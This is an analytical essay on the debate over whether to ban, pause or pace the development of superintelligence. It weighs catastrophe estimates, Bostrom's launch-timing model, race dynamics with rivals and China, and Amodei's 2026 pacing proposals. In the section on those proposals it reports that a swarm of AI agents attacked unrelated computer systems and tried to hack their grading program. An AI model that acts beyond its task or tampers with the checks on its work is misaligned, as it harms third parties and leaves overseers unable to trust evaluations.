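Max Harms, who works with the book's authors at MIRI, responds to criticism of it in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He writes that the book predicts doom only if someone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and offers hope if people stop. He sees a ban as a way to buy time for alignment research, which is his own job, so "ban or bust" is unfair if it means that MIRI considers such research futile. Harms also doesn't think a short introductory book should leave readers as pessimistic as its authors.

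Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple stage fallacy". You can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability, especially if you overlook other routes to the same outcome. The same method can also make an event look too likely. If you assumed a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, you would get a 63% chance of dying from it. Harms's objection is a fair reason to be wary of the 2.6% estimate, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is nearly certain. Yudkowsky himself relied on multiplying probabilities when he warned against piling up improbable hopes.

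The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks the book gives readers the wrong strategy. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and put his own estimate at 1–10%. He favors an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, in which many technical and political measures, including ways to slow AI down, each reduce the risk a little. If doom is 95% likely but these measures could raise the chance of survival from 5% to 10%, the limit for a ban with a 10% chance of rescue drops from 66% to 31%. One commenter objected that the measures would probably leave the risk above 50%. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure they would fail.

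MacAskill worries that a badly implemented ban could let developers who are behind catch up, so that more of them would be racing if work resumed too soon. He also worries about plans that concentrate AI development in very few hands, and about people deciding that a ban is impossible and giving up. He described a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, and dismissed it as a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was a big factor. If so, the article did the kind of harm that Yudkowsky had warned about a year earlier, by keeping money from other safety work. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who also finds the book overconfident and warns of the costs of a shutdown, but calls the book "a much-needed missing piece" because he thinks the world isn't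 worried enough.

### How far the estimates differ

The table applies the rule to figures from the debate over the book. Bensinger cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as giving humanity even odds of survival. Bentham's Bulldog lists the estimates of the researcher Carl Shulman, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no exact percentage, so the table uses 95% to represent near-certainty.

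| Whose estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Highest tolerable *d* if *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Shulman | 20% | 2.4% |
| Lifland, Alexander | about 33% | 4.8% |
| Hinton | about 50% | 9% |
| Near-certainty | 95% | 66% |

Surveys give lower figures. Bentham's Bulldog reports a median estimate of about 5% among AI experts in 2023, and estimates usually below 1% among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. But he concedes that superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

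Some of these numbers cover extinction, and others cover any permanent loss of human control. Some also factor in the chance that people stop in time, and Harms objects to using that hope as a reason not to worry. In the 2.6% estimate, Bentham's Bulldog includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence and the chance of a shutdown after a near miss. Without those two possibilities, his figures give 7.2%, which is the better number for judging a ban if refusing one now means that nobody will stop later.

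A ban may be justified even without near-certain doom. Bensinger argues that building superintelligence as fast as possible is safe only if several doubtful assumptions all hold, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. He compares this to putting one's family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, which might make sense only if it were the last plane out of a war zone. MacAskill replied that the book argues for something much stronger than a 10% risk. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, agreed with MacAskill about the book but thought the weaker claims mattered most for decisions. The rule supports Shlegeris's view, because even a 10% chance of doom can justify a risk of about 8% for a ban with an 80% chance of rescue, though only about 1% for a ban with a 10% chance of rescue.

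## Building superintelligence soon because people die anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to publicize that danger, points out that everyone alive today will die even if no one builds it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery could kill the patient, who otherwise has only months to live. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and reverse aging.

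In this case, the status quo is doomed in the sense that everyone now alive will die. But they will die at different times, and their children will generally outlive them, whereas if superintelligence goes wrong, everyone will die at once, leaving no later generations. Bostrom can treat these outcomes as alike, apart from their timing, because he takes a "person-affecting perspective", which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who might be born later, for future work.

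### Bostrom's model

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97%.

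The limit is as high as 97% mostly because Bostrom assumes success would add so many years of life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, 40 more years are worth about 18 of today's years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit drops to 44%. He also accepts that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot.

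He then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *k*),

where *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch, *n* is the death rate after a successful one, and *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets *m* at 1/40 and *n* at 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the launch should go ahead once the risk is down to about 19%. Bostrom's tables give a wait of eight months if the risk starts at 20%, 9.4 years if it starts at 50% and 15.5 years if it starts at 95%. If research makes no progress, waiting is useless and the model favors an immediate launch even at 95%.

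Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real. Discounting can lengthen them a lot. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. A breakthrough against aging would also favor delay, since more people would live through the wait.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore advises developers to build it quickly and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

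The model overstates how many people die during a short wait. Its death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old. At that rate, the same formula gives the best time to launch as when the risk has fallen to about 6%, instead of 19%. A world that starts at 20% would then wait about 11 years, not eight months. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

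### Now, later or never

Even if building superintelligence now is better than never building it, waiting may be better still. Suppose success gives people 1,000 years of life, failure kills everyone, and a person otherwise has 40 years left. If building now has a 50% chance of success, it gives 500 expected years, compared with 40 from never building. If waiting ten years would raise the chance of success to 80%, but 10% of people would die in the meantime, each person would have a 72% chance of living to see a success. That chance is worth 720 years, and the wait itself adds about 9.5 expected years of life, for a total of about 730.

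The table changes one assumption at a time. Never building gives 40 years in every row.

| Assumption | Build now | Wait ten years | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 730 | Wait |
| Waiting raises the chance of success only to 54% | 500 | 496 | Now |
| 40% of people die during the wait | 500 | 488 | Now |
| The chance of success is already 75% | 750 | 730 | Now |
| 40% chance that the delay becomes a permanent ban | 500 | 454 | Now |
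| Success gives only 60 years | 30 | 53 | Wait |

Waiting is better in the original example if it raises the chance of success to at least about 55%, or if fewer than about 38% of people die first. Many people in their eighties are more likely than that to die during the wait, so an early launch could be in their interest even when it is bad for most people. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

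The example doesn't justify waiting forever. If a second decade of waiting would raise the chance of success only from 80% to 85%, it would be better to launch after the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of their book's online material. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy and say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. In the meantime, they would speed up medical research with narrow AI and preserve the brains of people who die so that later medicine might revive them. They think these options already give the sick and dying better odds than superintelligence would.

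That last claim depends heavily on their near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, and a dying person who put the risk from superintelligence at 20% could reasonably prefer to take that risk. But the objection to "now or never" holds whatever the risk, and Bostrom accepts it in his own timing model.

Bostrom's stronger point is that a delay might become permanent, or lead to a worse outcome than launching now. He warns that people who are neither old nor sick could keep postponing the launch. A pause could also push the work into secret or military programs. Or chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends. In the original example, waiting is the better choice unless the chance of a permanent ban is above about a third.

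### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom spent much of his career defending. If the survival of humanity counts, doom under the status quo is no longer certain. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct without superintelligence, and a successful launch would remove that danger entirely. Under the decision rule, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 10%. Bostrom's earlier work found that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

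An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), shows a similar gap. It found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and Binder worried that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more risk.

In the LessWrong comments on Bostrom's paper, a critic whom another commenter calls Oliver applied the reasoning to people in 1900. If they had 40 years left and a 5% chance of gaining 1,400, gambling would have raised their life expectancy to 70 years, but with a 95% chance that nobody alive today was ever born. Bostrom replied that governments do far more for current citizens than for future people, so a person-affecting view describes their behavior better than one that counts all possible people equally. Oliver answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

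Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He told his critics that it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying one part at a time is useful. This is a fair defense of the calculation, but it doesn't support the unqualified statement in his conclusion that surgery is the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, because the analogy doesn't fit a species that would otherwise survive.

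The analogy is also weak on consent, because a patient decides whether to risk their own life, while whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. Jan Kulveit, another critic in the comments, complained that the analysis leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and ignores much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children. Bostrom replied that the analysis can inform a choice without settling who should make it. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and notes that the paper doesn't mention consent. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but his guess illustrates that calculating life expectancy reveals little about which risks people would accept.

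### If we don't build it, someone worse will

Another argument for building superintelligence soon is that someone less careful will build it anyway, so careful developers should get there first. Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, makes a moderate version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

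Amodei isn't defending a gamble at any odds. He calls building AI too fast reckless, believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He says Anthropic's "race to the top" means setting an example and using competition for staff and customers to make other companies follow it, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

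His case for staying in the race still relies on an inevitability claim. If powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, its dangers count for much less against Anthropic building it. As in the 2011 debate final, the strength of the argument depends on how certain its arrival is. Suppose a careful company would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival a 50% chance, and whoever builds superintelligence first prevents the other from doing so. If the rival is sure to build it, the careful company should go first. If the rival has only a 50% chance of building it, holding back is safer, because the risk is 25% rather than 30%. The two choices are equally risky when the rival's chance of building it is 60%. If hurrying raises the careful company's risk to 45%, they are equally risky only when the rival's chance is 90%.

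Racing can also make the claim that a rival will build superintelligence true. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence induces other companies to race too. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If two companies would each hold back but don't trust the other to do so, each builds because it expects the other to, and both turn out to be right. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The same could be true of the belief that a rival will build superintelligence, although in that essay he also describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "inevitable".

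If Anthropic alone quit the race, its rivals would probably continue, as would China. But that supports a joint slowdown as much as it supports staying in front, and there are signs that rivals might agree to one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favorably to Amodei's September proposal. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed common limits on how far developers advance their models until they can understand and monitor them better. It is easy for a company to express support publicly, so this is weak evidence that any of them would actually slow down.

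China is a harder case. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests testing whether a race with China is inevitable before acting as if it were. The United States would first pause AI research, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would use up some of the American lead, which Lifland thinks is much shorter than the many years needed to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to slow China down.

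### The 2026 pacing proposals

In two essays, Amodei proposes an option between racing and stopping. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, partly because of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident also counts against Bostrom's plan to build powerful AI quickly and do the safety work once it exists, because a system powerful enough to be worth testing may be able to interfere with the tests.

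In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

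Forecasters expect these measures to gain much less than a year. The table combines Lifland's median estimates with those in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) and Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
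| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland); 126 days until superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
| Limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of companies' computing power | About a year until AI starts improving itself explosively (Larsen and Dean) |

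The pretraining delay is estimated to gain only 2–3 days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts aren't independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. Even so, they suggest that Amodei's waiting period would gain much less than the year or two he wants. Larsen and Dean's limit might gain a year, but they think even that would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up a more lasting agreement.

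A year's delay would be easy to justify even if only people now alive mattered. At the current death rate, about 0.76% of them would die during that year. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of going well, the delay would make up for those deaths by raising that chance to about 50.4%. With Bostrom's higher death rate, it would have to raise the chance to about 51.3%.

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf, who wants stronger regulation, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay gives these critics some support, since he writes that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing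 commercial advantage". Rules that protected Anthropic's lead could still make AI safer, but the conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies decide how long to wait.
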